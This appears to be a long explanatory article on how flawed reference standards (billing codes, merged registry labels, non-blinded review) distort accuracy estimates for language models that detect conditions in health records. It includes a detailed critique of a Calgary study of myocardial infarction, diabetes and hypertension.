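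Physicians also miss diagnoses. *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records* compared physicians with two GPT models at finding the same conditions in 250 patients. Of the 116 patients with high blood pressure, the physicians missed 6 and GPT-4 missed 2, so GPT-4 must have found at least four that the physicians missed. If the study had used the physicians' answers as the reference standard, those four would have counted as false positives, although GPT-4 made only one real false positive for this condition.

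### A perfect reader with a poor score

The same reasoning gives an exact result for a perfect detector, one that is right about every patient. Sensitivity is the share of reference-positive patients whom the detector flags. A perfect detector flags only those who truly have the condition, so its measured sensitivity is the share of reference-positive patients who truly have it. That is the PPV of the reference standard. Likewise, its measured specificity is the share of reference-negative patients who truly don't have the condition, which is the reference standard's NPV. In symbols, with D for the true condition, R for the reference label and T for the detector's answer:

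Measured sensitivity = P(T+ | R+) = P(D+ | R+) = PPV of the reference

Measured specificity = P(T− | R−) = P(D− | R−) = NPV of the reference

The 2022 Alberta hypertension codes show how much damage this can do. Take the nurses' labels as the truth, and imagine a reader who matches them perfectly but whom someone scores against the codes. For every 1,000 patients, the counts are:

| | Hypertension code | No hypertension code | Total |
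|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader answers yes | 131 | 313 | 444 |
| Perfect reader answers no | 14 | 542 | 556 |
| Total | 145 | 855 | 1,000 |

The reader appears to miss 14 of 145 cases and to flag 313 healthy people. With the unrounded figures from Pan, its measured sensitivity is 90.5%, which equals the codes' PPV, and its measured specificity is 63.4%, which equals their NPV. Likewise, its measured PPV of 29.5% equals the codes' sensitivity, and its measured NPV equals their specificity. A program that copied the codes, including their omissions, would score 100% on all four measures.

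The distortion is much smaller where the codes are good.

| Perfect reader scored against the 2022 codes | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 90.5% | 63.4% | 29.5% |
| Myocardial infarction | 87.6% | 93.1% | 39.8% |
| Diabetes | 95.1% | 97.6% | 89.7% |

A reader's scores against codes can also change because the codes' accuracy changes, even if the reader stays the same. The NPV of the hypertension codes was 87.9% in 2003, so the perfect reader's measured specificity would have fallen by almost 25 percentage points between the first cohort and the last.

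Real detectors make mistakes of their own. If their errors are unrelated to the errors in the reference standard, the measured figures are:

Measured sensitivity = PPV × Se + (1 − PPV) × (1 − Sp)

Measured specificity = NPV × Sp + (1 − NPV) × (1 − Se)

Here Se and Sp are the detector's true sensitivity and specificity, and PPV and NPV are those of the reference standard. A detector with a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 95% has a measured specificity of 63.9% when scored against the hypertension codes, slightly higher than the perfect reader's. This happens because the detector misses some of the patients whom the codes also miss, and those misses are counted as true negatives. A team that used these codes to choose the more specific of the two would pick the detector, even though the perfect reader is more specific.

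Even careful chart review can make a detector's measured sensitivity misleading when a condition is rare. Suppose reviewers have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and 2% of patients have the disease. Among 1,000 patients, the reviewers correctly label 19 of the 20 cases and wrongly label about 10 of the other 980 patients as positive. A perfect detector would find only 19 of the roughly 29 patients they labeled positive, so its measured sensitivity would be about 66%. This is a good reason to have a second person check every positive label for a rare disease.

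### An obesity study with two reference standards

In July 2026 the *International Journal of Obesity* published a study that compared one language model's answers with both billing codes and human judgements. The details here come from HCC Buddy's *A new study graded an AI comorbidity reader against billing codes* (2026), an article on a website for medical coders. The model read 350 discharge summaries of 341 adults with obesity from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and decided whether each summary documented type 2 diabetes, hypertension, hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) and obstructive sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep).

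The main reference standard was the ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes from the same hospital stays. The model's F1 scores against these codes ranged from 0.815 to 0.948. The researchers then compared its answers with a manual review of all 350 summaries.

| | Patients with a code | Accuracy against manual review | Approximate disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 45.4% | 96.3% | 13 |
| Hypertension | 60.0% | 97.1% | 10 |
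| Hyperlipidaemia | 55.4% | 86.3% | 48 |
| Sleep apnoea | 29.4% | 96.6% | 12 |

Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but a rough conversion is possible for hypertension. The codes identified 210 patients. If the reviewers found at least that many, ten disagreements between them and the model would give an F1 of at least 0.97, higher than any F1 the model achieved against the codes. The model therefore probably agreed better with the reviewers than with the codes about hypertension, as one would expect if the codes were less reliable than the reviewers' labels. Manual review does not always produce a high score, however. For hyperlipidaemia, the model and the reviewers disagreed about nearly one summary in seven.

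The manual review is more informative than the codes only if the reviewers worked without seeing the model's answers. It also does not settle which diagnoses are correct. The study calls for "validation against clinical expert review" and an investigation of the discrepancies before anyone uses the model in practice.

HCC Buddy raises another objection, from the point of view of professional coders. A coder has to decide whether the doctor dealt with the condition during that visit and described it precisely enough for a particular code. The study tested neither. If a hospital bills for an old diagnosis that the record does not support, a model can agree with the code and still be no help to an auditor. The site advises coders to ask vendors who quote an accuracy figure what they measured it against, and researchers would do well to ask the same.

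### When the method helps to make the label

Incorporation bias arises when the method under test contributes to the reference standard. Suppose a research team counts any of the 1,000 Alberta patients as having hypertension if they have either a nurse's label or a code for it. The 14 patients with a mistaken code then count as true cases. The codes can no longer produce a false positive, so their PPV rises from about 90% to 100% and their specificity from 97.5% to 100%. Their sensitivity also rises, from 29.5% to 31.7% (145 of 458). The perfect reader appears to miss those 14 patients, so its sensitivity drops to 96.9%.

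Teams combine sources because each one catches cases that the others miss. However, the combined label is not a fair standard for comparing one of those sources with a method that did not contribute to it. The Calgary study has this problem because codes helped to define its diabetes and hypertension labels.

A language model can influence the reference standard if reviewers see its answer and supporting quotation before they decide, because some will accept an answer that they would not have reached alone. Blinded review prevents this by having reviewers work from the original chart without seeing the model's output or the codes. A team can still use a model to speed up labelling of training data, as long as it keeps a separate set labelled by blinded reviewers for the final test.

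Blinding does not remove errors that come from the chart. A nurse and a model may both record hypertension because of the same mistakenly copied "HTN", and their agreement will then be counted as correct. The codes might not contain this error, because a coder may leave the condition out. Chart review can therefore favour the model over the codes, particularly if the aim is to learn who really has the disease. A laboratory database or measured blood pressures would provide a more independent check.

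### Checking only the flagged patients

Researchers often review the charts of patients who have a code for the diagnosis but few or no charts of patients who don't, which causes verification bias. They cannot estimate sensitivity if they review no uncoded charts, and they overestimate it if they review a few and pool the results without correcting for the sampling.

The error would be large for the Alberta hypertension codes. Suppose researchers read all 145 coded charts and a random 86 of the 855 uncoded ones, and find hypertension in 31 of the 86. The codes would have identified 131 of the 162 cases in the charts read, so apparent sensitivity would be too high, at 81%. Apparent specificity would be too low, at 80% instead of 97.5%.

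Scaling the 31 cases found in 86 charts up to all 855 uncoded patients gives about 308 cases, which lowers sensitivity to 131/439, or 30%. Sampling error puts the estimate between roughly 25% and 36%. Although that range is wide, just 86 extra chart reviews were enough to show that the codes miss most cases.

Scaling up the results does not correct the bias in a sample that was not random. If reviewers choose uncoded charts because the patients take blood pressure drugs, they will overestimate how many cases the codes missed. The obesity study that used measured body mass index has a related problem, because it could include only adults with a recorded measurement. Doctors may be more likely to record one when a patient's weight concerns them, so the accuracy the study found for obesity codes may not apply to adults who were not measured.

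### Rechecking only the disagreements

Rechecking the chart when a model disagrees with the reference standard can reveal mistakes in the labels. In the multiple sclerosis study, for example, the researchers judged that 45 of GPT-5.2's 83 false positives were probably correct. But if a team corrects labels only where the model and the reference standard disagree, the recalculated scores unfairly favor the model. This is known as discrepant-resolution bias.

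A hypothetical example shows how large the advantage can be. A coin toss classifies each of 2,000 patients as having hypertension or not. The patients have the same mix of hypertension and codes as the 2022 Alberta cohort, and the coin's true sensitivity and specificity are both 50%. An infallible expert then rechecks every patient for whom the coin and the code disagree.

| Coin | Code | Patients | With hypertension | Final labels |
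|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 145 | 131 | 145 positive, none rechecked |
| No | Yes | 145 | 131 | 131 positive, 14 negative |
| Yes | No | 855 | 313 | 313 positive, 542 negative |
| No | No | 855 | 313 | 855 negative, none rechecked |

The final labels contain 589 positive patients, and the coin flagged 458 of them, so its sensitivity is now 78% and its specificity is 62%. Its sensitivity rose by 28 points even though the expert made no mistakes. Most of that gain comes from the last row, where 313 people with hypertension are labeled negative because the coin and the code both happened to miss them.

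Two-way adjudication avoids this. Reviewers recheck the patients who are positive only according to the model, those who are positive only according to the reference, and a random sample of those on whom the two agree. They should not know which group a chart came from. The team then scales each group's results up to the group's full size, so if reviewers read a tenth of a group's charts, each of those charts counts ten times. In the coin example, a random sample from the last row would quickly reveal the problem, because more than a third of those patients have hypertension. If rechecking everyone is too expensive, the team can publish the original scores and report the review of disagreements separately, as the multiple sclerosis researchers did.

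### Estimating accuracy without a trusted label

Sometimes no available label is accurate enough to serve as the reference standard. A latent class model can then treat the true condition as unknown and estimate it from the pattern of agreement among several methods, such as ICD-10 codes, a nurse's review and a language model, without assuming that any of them is correct.

The method relies on the fact that accurate methods tend to agree with each other. Let p be the prevalence and J be a method's Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). If two methods make unrelated errors, the covariance between their yes-or-no answers, a measure of how strongly the answers move together, is:

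Covariance of methods 1 and 2 = p × (1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

Suppose the covariance between the nurse and the language model is three times the covariance between the nurse and the codes. The nurse's accuracy and the prevalence are factors in both covariances, so they cancel when one is divided by the other. We can therefore conclude, without knowing which patients had the condition, that the language model's Youden index is three times that of the codes.

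Fitting the model to a single group of patients requires at least three methods. With three methods, there are seven numbers to estimate: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent figures. Two methods supply only three figures for five unknowns. A team with only two methods can apply them in two groups with different prevalence, such as a heart unit and a surgical ward, but then has to assume that each method is equally accurate in both groups.

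A latent class model's main weakness is its assumption that the methods' errors are unrelated. A nurse and a language model read the same notes, so a misleading sentence can cause both to make the same error. Shared errors raise the covariance between their results, so the model overestimates the accuracy of both and underestimates that of the ICD-10 codes. The problem would probably be worse with two language models. Statisticians can add terms for shared errors, but estimating these terms requires more methods or outside information. It is also unclear what the estimated condition represents, since it is defined only by what the methods have in common. A latent class model is therefore most useful alongside a sample of carefully adjudicated charts, as a check on how much the conclusions depend on one reference standard.

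### What the reporting guidelines require

Readers can look for these biases only if a study describes how it made its labels. The main checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy is STARD, which appears in EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015). In STARD's vocabulary, the method under test is the index test. Several items bear directly on the reference standard. Authors should:

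- describe the reference standard, how they defined a positive result, and why they chose it if there were alternatives
- state whether the people who assessed the reference standard knew the results of the index test, and the reverse
- explain how they handled missing and indeterminate results for both
- report the time between the two
- publish the table that sets the results of one against the other

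For case detection, readers can judge much of the risk of incorporation bias from the item on blinding. They can use the full table to calculate measures missing from the paper.

STARD-AI is the version of STARD for studies of AI systems. It covers health records as well as medical images, according to the plan for the guideline, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* explains that STARD-AI keeps the core principles of STARD and puts new emphasis on where the data came from, how they were annotated and prepared, and whether the system was tested elsewhere.

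TRIPOD-LLM applies to any study that develops, tunes, writes prompts for or evaluates a large language model, according to EQUATOR Network's *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. It therefore covers a case detection study even if the researchers only wrote a prompt for an existing model. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies of kidney care, used the checklist and found that the studies frequently gave incomplete information about their data, often left out details of their prompts and seldom shared their code.

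These rules cover what a study discloses. The EQUATOR Network warns against using STARD to judge a study's quality and recommends separate tools for that, such as QUADAS-2. A team could fully satisfy the blinding item by reporting that its reviewers saw the model's answers, but this would not make its accuracy figures more reliable.

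## The Calgary study of myocardial infarction, diabetes and hypertension

Pan and colleagues compared their pipeline with ICD-10 codes in the same 3,088 heart patients. The model found somewhat more cases of infarction than the codes did, many more of hypertension, and about the same number of diabetes. It also gave many more false positives for all three conditions. The comparison is hard to interpret because the codes helped to define the reference standard, and some of the model's false positives were probably real cases.

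### Patients and labels

Pan and colleagues studied all the 2015 inpatients in CREATE, an Alberta research database that links the notes and discharge codes of heart patients to a registry called APPROACH. Martin, Har and colleagues (2024), who used the same database in *Developing a Computational Phenotype of the Fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction*, describe the registry as covering everyone in the province who has cardiac catheterization, a procedure in which doctors pass a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart. The 2015 inpatients had 551,095 notes in total. Their median age was 64, and 70% were men.

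According to the reference labels, 1,710 patients (55.4%) had an infarction, 854 (27.7%) had diabetes and 2,035 (65.9%) had hypertension. The reported numbers of patients with two or three of these conditions imply that only 326 had none. Most patients labelled as free of one condition therefore had at least one of the others, which makes false positives difficult to avoid in this group.

*Enhancing Disease Detection in Electronic Medical Records* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier summary of the study, reported 325 more patients than the full paper (3,413 in total) but the same number of notes. The full paper does not explain why the number of patients fell while the number of notes stayed the same. The results were similar in both versions, although the model's specificity for each condition was two to three percentage points lower in the earlier one.

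The labels began as registry entries. Before each procedure, nurses, doctors and technicians ask the patient about other conditions and check the medical records (Southern, James and colleagues, 2018, *Expanding the impact of a longstanding Canadian cardiac registry through data linkage*). Staff enter the answers in fixed fields with set definitions.

It is unclear exactly what the infarction label means. Pan and colleagues call the condition acute myocardial infarction but describe the registry item as "a history of acute myocardial infarction". The registry has had separate fields for a previous infarction and for an infarction as the reason for the procedure. If Doreen Pike had another catheterization next year, she would be positive in only one of them. Anyone studying new heart attacks would need to know which field supplied the label.

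### Results for the model, the codes and both together

The table gives the published results. The model's figures use its yes-or-no answers together with the test values it extracted from the notes.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarction: codes | 84.0% | 87.0% | 89.4% | 80.6% |
| Infarction: model | 88.3% | 63.4% | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Infarction: model and codes combined | 94.9% | 60.4% | 76.6% | 89.7% |
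| Diabetes: codes | 91.2% | 97.9% | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Diabetes: model | 91.0% | 85.5% | 70.5% | 96.1% |
| Diabetes: model and codes combined | 93.6% | 85.2% | 70.1% | 97.3% |
| Hypertension: codes | 80.0% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Hypertension: model | 94.3% | 32.6% | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| Hypertension: model and codes combined | 96.2% | 32.2% | 72.4% | 81.9% |

Pan and colleagues did not publish the patient counts behind these percentages, but we can estimate them. Sensitivity times the number of patients with the condition gives the true positives, and specificity times the number without it gives the true negatives.

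| | Cases found | Cases missed | False positives | Share of all patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarction: codes | 1,436 | 274 | 179 | 52% |
| Infarction: model | 1,510 | 200 | 504 | 65% |
| Diabetes: codes | 779 | 75 | 47 | 27% |
| Diabetes: model | 777 | 77 | 324 | 36% |
| Hypertension: codes | 1,628 | 407 | 81 | 55% |
| Hypertension: model | 1,919 | 116 | 710 | 85% |

These counts are approximate, partly because of rounding. The published PPVs and NPVs for infarction also fit a prevalence of about 57% rather than 55.4%, so the calculations may have left out some patients.

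The codes missed 407 of the 2,035 patients with hypertension. The model missed only 116 but wrongly flagged 710 of the 1,053 patients without it. Estimates of the prevalence of hypertension would therefore be 55% using the codes and 85% using the model, compared with 65.9% by the reference labels.

The model's PPV for hypertension was 72.2%, only 6.3 percentage points higher than the 65.9% that flagging every patient would have given. Its negative answers were not very informative either, because it left only about 459 patients unflagged and a quarter of them had hypertension.

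For infarction, the model found 74 more cases than the codes but also gave 325 more false positives. For diabetes, it found two fewer cases and gave 277 more false positives. The codes scored higher for all three conditions on Youden's index, which weights sensitivity and specificity equally (0.71 against 0.52 for infarction, 0.89 against 0.77 for diabetes, and 0.72 against 0.27 for hypertension).

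### Did the model improve on the codes?

In the abstract of the journal article, Pan and colleagues state that, compared with the codes, the model "demonstrated improved sensitivity and negative predictive value across all conditions". Their results support this in three of the six comparisons. The model had higher sensitivity for infarction and hypertension, and a higher negative predictive value (NPV) for hypertension. It was slightly below the codes on sensitivity for diabetes (91.0% against 91.2%), NPV for diabetes (96.1% against 96.8%) and NPV for infarction (80.0% against 80.6%).

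These three shortfalls are so small that they are better described as ties. The difference in sensitivity for diabetes amounts to about two patients. Still, the model did not improve on the codes in these comparisons, whereas someone who read only the abstract would expect it to find more people with diabetes than the codes do.

The statement is correct for the model and codes combined, and the authors do apply it to the combination in the discussion section. However, part of that improvement is automatic. If a patient counts as positive whenever either method flags them, the combination keeps every case that the codes found, so its sensitivity cannot be lower than that of the codes alone.

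The paper's confidence intervals are too narrow, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The paper gives an interval of 88.2% to 88.4% for the model's sensitivity for infarction, but the Wilson formula gives 86.7% to 89.7% for 1,710 patients with infarctions. An interval as narrow as the paper's would require about 400,000 such patients. For the model's specificity for hypertension, the paper gives 32.5% to 32.7%, while the Wilson interval is 29.8% to 35.5%.

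The clearest error is the confidence interval for the PPV of the prompt that only extracted troponin values. The paper gives this PPV as 50.0%, with an interval of 47.8% to 52.2%. But the published sensitivity, specificity and PPV imply that the prompt flagged either two or four patients, half of whom had infarctions. For two correct flags out of four, the Wilson interval is 15% to 85%. The authors do not explain how they calculated their intervals, which are unreliable. The model's specificity for hypertension is far too low to be due to chance, but the small differences for diabetes and in the NPV for infarction could easily be.

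### How the codes entered the reference standard

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the codes' good results are to be expected because the reference standard included codes. They do not give the exact rule for merging the codes with the registry entries, but the registry has a standard one. The registry's researchers devised it because staff often left fields blank, and Southern, Norris and colleagues (2008) adapted it to ICD-10 in *An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data*. Of 86,649 patients who had catheterization between 1995 and 2006, 58.9% had at least one blank field, and the hypertension field was blank for 11.2%.

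The rule first treats every blank field as "absent", then marks a condition as present if either the registry or the codes from the same hospital stay show it. A code can therefore fill a blank or overrule a registry entry of "absent". The 2008 paper justifies this by the high specificity of diagnosis codes, which rarely record a condition the patient doesn't have. Ten years later, the registry was still applying the merge every year. It could link 98% of its records to codes, and the codes added information to about half of those.

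If Pan and colleagues had used this rule and then tested the same codes, every patient with a code would have counted as a case, so the codes' specificity and PPV would both have been 100%. They reported specificities of 87.0%, 97.9% and 92.3%, so they either merged the codes and registry labels by a different rule or tested different codes from those used in the labels. Martin, Har and colleagues write only that codes "supplemented" the registry labels in this database, which could describe several rules.

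Different code lists may partly explain the false positives for infarction. The registry's merge uses I21 to I23 for a current infarction and I25.2 for a previous one, while the list researchers commonly use combines I21, I22 and I25.2. If the labels covered only current infarctions, patients with a code for an old one would have counted as false positives. That would fit the codes' specificity, which was lowest for infarction. Different lists cannot explain the 81 false positives for hypertension, because the registry uses the standard codes for that condition. Those may have occurred because the merge filled only blank fields or because the codes came from different hospital stays.

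An older study gives some idea of how much the merge raised the codes' agreement with the registry. *Validity of Canadian discharge abstract data for hypertension and diabetes* (Jiang, Southern and colleagues, 2016) tested codes against the same registry for 63,483 patients between 2002 and 2013. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.50 to 0.62 for hypertension and from 0.80 to 0.89 for diabetes. The reconstructed counts for Pan and colleagues' patients give 0.67 and 0.90, just above each range. If the older study used registry entries from before the merge, as its abstract suggests, the merge raised agreement, but probably not by much.

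Pan and colleagues also cite studies in which codes had no part in the reference standard.

| Sensitivity of codes | In this study | In the studies the authors cite |
|---|---|---|
| Infarction | 84.0% | 72% |
| Diabetes | 91.2% | 63% to 84% |
| Hypertension | 80.0% | 47% to 78% |

The 47% comes from *Hypertension identification using inpatient clinical notes from electronic medical records* (Martin, D'Souza and colleagues, 2023), which studied 3,040 randomly chosen Calgary inpatients discharged in the first half of 2015. The hospitals used the same electronic record system, and nurses reviewed the charts to create the labels. In that city and year, the codes thus found fewer than half of ordinary inpatients with hypertension but 80% of the heart patients who had it.

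The merge may explain some of that gap, but coders may also be more likely to record hypertension in heart patients. The two explanations are hard to separate without the unmerged registry labels.

The sensitivity of 91.2% for diabetes is not surprising, even if the merge did not raise it, because Canadian coders must record diabetes whenever a doctor documents it. *Demographics, medication use, and admission characteristics of patients hospitalized with diabetes*, a study of eight Ontario hospitals, found that diabetes codes had a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 98.8% against manual chart review.

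### What the false positives were

Pan and colleagues examined the model's false positives and sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis stated in the notes but absent from the labels | 25% | "NSTEMI", hypertension or diabetes in a discharge summary |
| Strong signs of the condition | 40–50% | Chest pain with raised troponin; blood pressure of 192/102; metformin |
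| Personal or family history | 15% | An earlier infarction; a parent's diabetes |
| Other errors | 10–20% | Acute coronary syndrome read as infarction; normal blood pressure read as high |

Acute coronary syndrome includes both infarction and unstable angina. In unstable angina, the heart is short of blood but its muscle has not died. Many patients who need urgent catheterization have one or the other, so a model that treats the term as a synonym for infarction will often misclassify them.

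The authors consider the model's answers in the 25% group reasonable and attribute the disagreement to the labels, because registry staff differed in how thoroughly they collected diagnoses. If a quarter of the 710 false positives for hypertension (about 178 patients) really had the condition, the model would have 532 false positives and still 343 true negatives. Its specificity would rise from 32.6% to about 39% and its PPV, using the reconstructed counts, from 73% to 80%. It would still be wrong about six in ten patients without hypertension.

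Specificity depends much more on the 40–50% group. If all of those patients had hypertension too, about 70% of the false positives would be real cases and specificity would be about 62%. But then 82% of all patients in the study would have hypertension, instead of 65.9%, and the registry staff would have missed almost 500 cases despite asking patients directly. Some of these patients probably did have hypertension, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

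In these patients, drugs are poor evidence of hypertension. The false positives included patients on ramipril, which doctors also prescribe after infarctions. The published overlaps imply that 663 of the 1,053 patients without hypertension (63%) had an infarction, so a model that took ramipril as a sign of hypertension would wrongly diagnose a large share of them. Some of the high blood pressure readings may also have been temporary, caused by pain or anxiety. The authors do not report how many false positives rested on drugs alone, so reliance on drugs is only a plausible explanation for the low specificity.

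Some independent evidence suggests that the labels missed cases of infarction. Martin, Har and colleagues applied a computer rule to 11,685 hospital episodes between 2013 and 2017 from the same database. The rule checked for a changing troponin level and then for signs of infarction in the written electrocardiogram report. Among patients without an infarction label who had two troponin tests within six hours, 10.0% met the rule's criteria for infarction, and another 12.9% met only the criteria for acute injury to the heart muscle.

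If a quarter of the model's 504 false positives for infarction were real infarctions, they would make up 9% of the patients without an infarction label, which is close to that 10.0%. This match is encouraging but weak evidence, because the rule is sometimes wrong and the 10.0% applies only to patients with two tests close together. Correcting the labels for this quarter would raise the model's specificity for infarction from 63% to about 70%. Correcting a quarter of the false positives for diabetes would raise specificity from 85.5% to about 89%.

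These corrections also favor the model, because the authors looked for label errors only among its false positives, not among the patients on whom it agreed with the registry. They do not report how many records they read or how the shares differed between conditions. A quarter of all false positives could be half of those for diabetes and very few of those for hypertension.

Other methods produced far fewer false positives from Calgary notes. Martin, D'Souza and colleagues used cTAKES, a program that maps different wordings, such as "HTN" and "high blood pressure", to a single medical concept and marks mentions that are negated or refer to a relative. They trained machine learning models on its output and found that even a simple search for the concept of hypertension worked well. Their methods had sensitivity and PPV above 90%. Because 48.5% of the patients had hypertension, these figures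 imply a specificity of about 90% or more.

*Exploring the reliability of inpatient EMR algorithms for diabetes identification* (2023), which Pan and colleagues also cite, reports similar success for diabetes. A method that searched all document types had a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 98% and a PPV of 94%. The codes had the same specificity but a sensitivity of 84%.

The tasks differed. The nurses marked hypertension as present if the chart documented the diagnosis, which is exactly what a concept search looks for, while the registry staff could also rely on the patient's own account. The patients in the hypertension study were also ordinary inpatients, with fewer heart drugs that could mislead a program. Even so, a fair test of the language model would include a concept search on the same 3,088 patients, because a hospital that can get good results from a simpler program has little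 reason to run a language model for 20 hours.

### Counting either answer, or requiring both

Pan and colleagues do not explain how they combined the model with the codes, but their results fit an either-positive rule, under which a patient is classified as having the condition if the model, the codes or both indicate it. Sensitivity rose and specificity fell for every condition, as expected under this rule.

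The combined results also show how often the two methods agreed, which the paper does not report. For example, the codes found 1,436 infarctions and the combination found 1,623, so the model must have found 187 that the codes missed. The same subtraction gives the rest of this table.

| | Infarction | Diabetes | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 1,710 | 854 | 2,035 |
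| Found by both | 1,323 | 757 | 1,589 |
| Found by the model alone | 187 | 20 | 330 |
| Found by the codes alone | 113 | 22 | 39 |
| Missed by both | 87 | 55 | 77 |
| Patients without the condition | 1,378 | 2,234 | 1,053 |
| Wrongly flagged by both | 137 | 40 | 77 |
| Wrongly flagged by the model alone | 367 | 284 | 633 |
| Wrongly flagged by the codes alone | 42 | 7 | 4 |
| Correctly left out by both | 832 | 1,903 | 339 |

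McNemar's test uses these counts to check whether the difference in sensitivity is more than chance. The statistic is 17.8 for infarction and 228 for hypertension, both far above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the model was significantly more sensitive for those two conditions. For diabetes the statistic is 0.02, which indicates no significant difference.

The table also shows how many cases and false positives the model would add to those from the codes alone. For hypertension, it adds 330 cases and 633 false positives, or about two false positives for each extra case. The ratio is about the same for infarction. For diabetes, the model adds only 20 cases and 284 false positives, or about 14 false positives for each extra case. A hospital that already has the codes would gain very little by using this model to find diabetes.

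Combining two methods works best when they miss different patients. For infarction, combining the model with the codes gave a sensitivity of 94.9%. The model missed 11.7% of cases and the codes missed 16.0%, so if their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.9% of cases (11.7% × 16.0%) and the combined sensitivity would have been 98.1%.

The difference is greatest for diabetes. If the two methods' errors were independent, together they would have missed about 7 of the 854 patients, but they missed 55. The codes also missed most of the patients whom the model missed, probably because both methods depend on what staff wrote in the chart. If a patient told the registry nurse about diabetes that the hospital notes never mentioned, neither the coder nor the model could find it. A better model would not find such patients, although a laboratory database might.

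The opposite approach is a both-positive rule, which counts a patient as having the condition only if the model and the codes agree. Pan and colleagues do not report results for it, but their figures are enough to calculate them:

Share flagged by both = share flagged by the model + share flagged by the codes − share flagged by either

The share of patients flagged by both methods is the sum of the shares flagged by each, minus the share flagged by at least one. Among patients with infarctions, it is 88.3% + 84.0% − 94.9%, or 77.4%, which is the sensitivity of the both-positive rule. Among patients without infarctions, it is 36.6% + 13.0% − 39.6%, or 10.0%, so the rule's specificity is 90.0%.

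| | Either positive, published | Either positive, if errors were independent | Both positive, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infarction: sensitivity | 94.9% | 98.1% | 77.4% |
| Infarction: specificity | 60.4% | 55.2% | 90.0% |
| Diabetes: sensitivity | 93.6% | 99.2% | 88.6% |
| Diabetes: specificity | 85.2% | 83.7% | 98.2% |
| Hypertension: sensitivity | 96.2% | 98.9% | 78.1% |
| Hypertension: specificity | 32.2% | 30.1% | 92.7% |

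Requiring the model and the codes to agree is much more specific than using the model alone, but it barely improves on the codes alone. For infarction, specificity is three points higher than with the codes alone, but sensitivity is almost seven points lower. For hypertension and diabetes, specificity rises by less than half a point. The model rarely corrects the codes' false positives because it usually flags the same patients, including 77 of 81 for hypertension, 40 of 47 for diabetes and 137 of 179 for infarction.

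For diabetes, at least, the registry is probably wrong when both the coder and the model found the disease in a patient's chart but the registry did not record it. Among patients without diabetes according to the registry, the model flagged only 14.5% overall, but 85% of those with a diabetes code. If all 40 patients with both a code and a model flag had diabetes, the codes' specificity would be 99.7% instead of 97.9%. However, the coder and the model may occasionally have relied on the same mistaken sentence, so someone would have to check the charts to be sure.

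### The authors' case for the method

Pan and colleagues present the pipeline as a practical alternative for conditions that codes often miss. Martin, D'Souza and colleagues report that coders in Alberta had a quota of 25 charts a day, and that an estimated 80% of charts lacked the discharge summary or operative report when coded. A program that can read notes during a patient's stay avoids both problems. The pipeline also needs no hand-labelled notes for training, and the hospital can run it behind its own firewall.

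The authors recommend the model, alone or with the codes, where finding cases matters more than avoiding false positives, as in managing chronic disease, where a follow-up test can rule out people who don't have the condition. They add that patients with suspicious signs may benefit from early attention even if they have no diagnosis. This argument is strongest for hypertension, because measuring blood pressure again is cheap. But the model flagged 85% of the patients in the study, so measuring everyone's blood pressure without using the model would be almost as simple.

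They also propose the pipeline for disease surveillance, partly because the monthly shares of patients it flagged in 2015 followed those in the reference labels. For hypertension, however, it followed the trend but got the level wrong. It would also understate real changes in prevalence, because the share of patients flagged changes by the true change multiplied by Youden's index, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With an index of 0.27, a ten-percentage-point rise in hypertension would appear as a rise of less than three points.

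The authors also suggest using the model's accuracy to measure how well staff document each condition. They note that the model did best on diabetes, which coders in Alberta must record. But accuracy also depends on the prompt, the model and the labels. The low specificity for hypertension may have more to do with heart drugs than with poor documentation, since the success of the concept search suggests that Calgary staff documented hypertension clearly.

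The authors list the model's small size as a limitation and want the false positives examined more closely. They tested the pipeline only on heart patients in Calgary, so its accuracy elsewhere is unknown. They also warn that writing prompts takes a lot of trial and error, and that prompts cannot make up for a model's weak reasoning or medical knowledge.

The team chose the model's settings by trying different combinations, and reported the prompts that performed better than more detailed ones. They do not describe a separate group of patients for making these choices. If they used the same patients to make the choices and to test the final model, the published accuracy is probably a little too high.

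Members of the team have since studied patients whose labels come from chart review. In *Application of EMR data-based LLM-based Disease Identification Framework*, Lee, Martin and colleagues used a cohort of 10,659 patients to test whether case definitions based on language models predict deaths in hospital better than codes do.

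## Other comparisons of language models with diagnosis codes

In Calgary, the language model found only 20 cases of diabetes that the codes had missed, but 330 of hypertension. Canadian coders must record diabetes but can leave out hypertension. Similarly, in studies of other conditions, the codes roughly matched a language model for a disease that specialists diagnose by biopsy, but did far worse for symptoms, which coders seldom record.

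### A disease that specialists diagnose by biopsy

The codes did best in the study of eosinophilic esophagitis, an inflammatory disease of the gullet. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* used a random sample of 300 patients from Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia. All had a biopsy report containing the word "eosinophil", a type of white blood cell, and a clinic note from the 60 days before the biopsy. Reports containing "no eosinophils" also qualified, so the sample included many people without the disease.

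One of the researchers reviewed the records to create the reference standard. Patients counted as having the disease if a clinic note stated an earlier diagnosis, or if the biopsy showed at least 15 eosinophils per microscope field and the notes described symptoms such as trouble swallowing.

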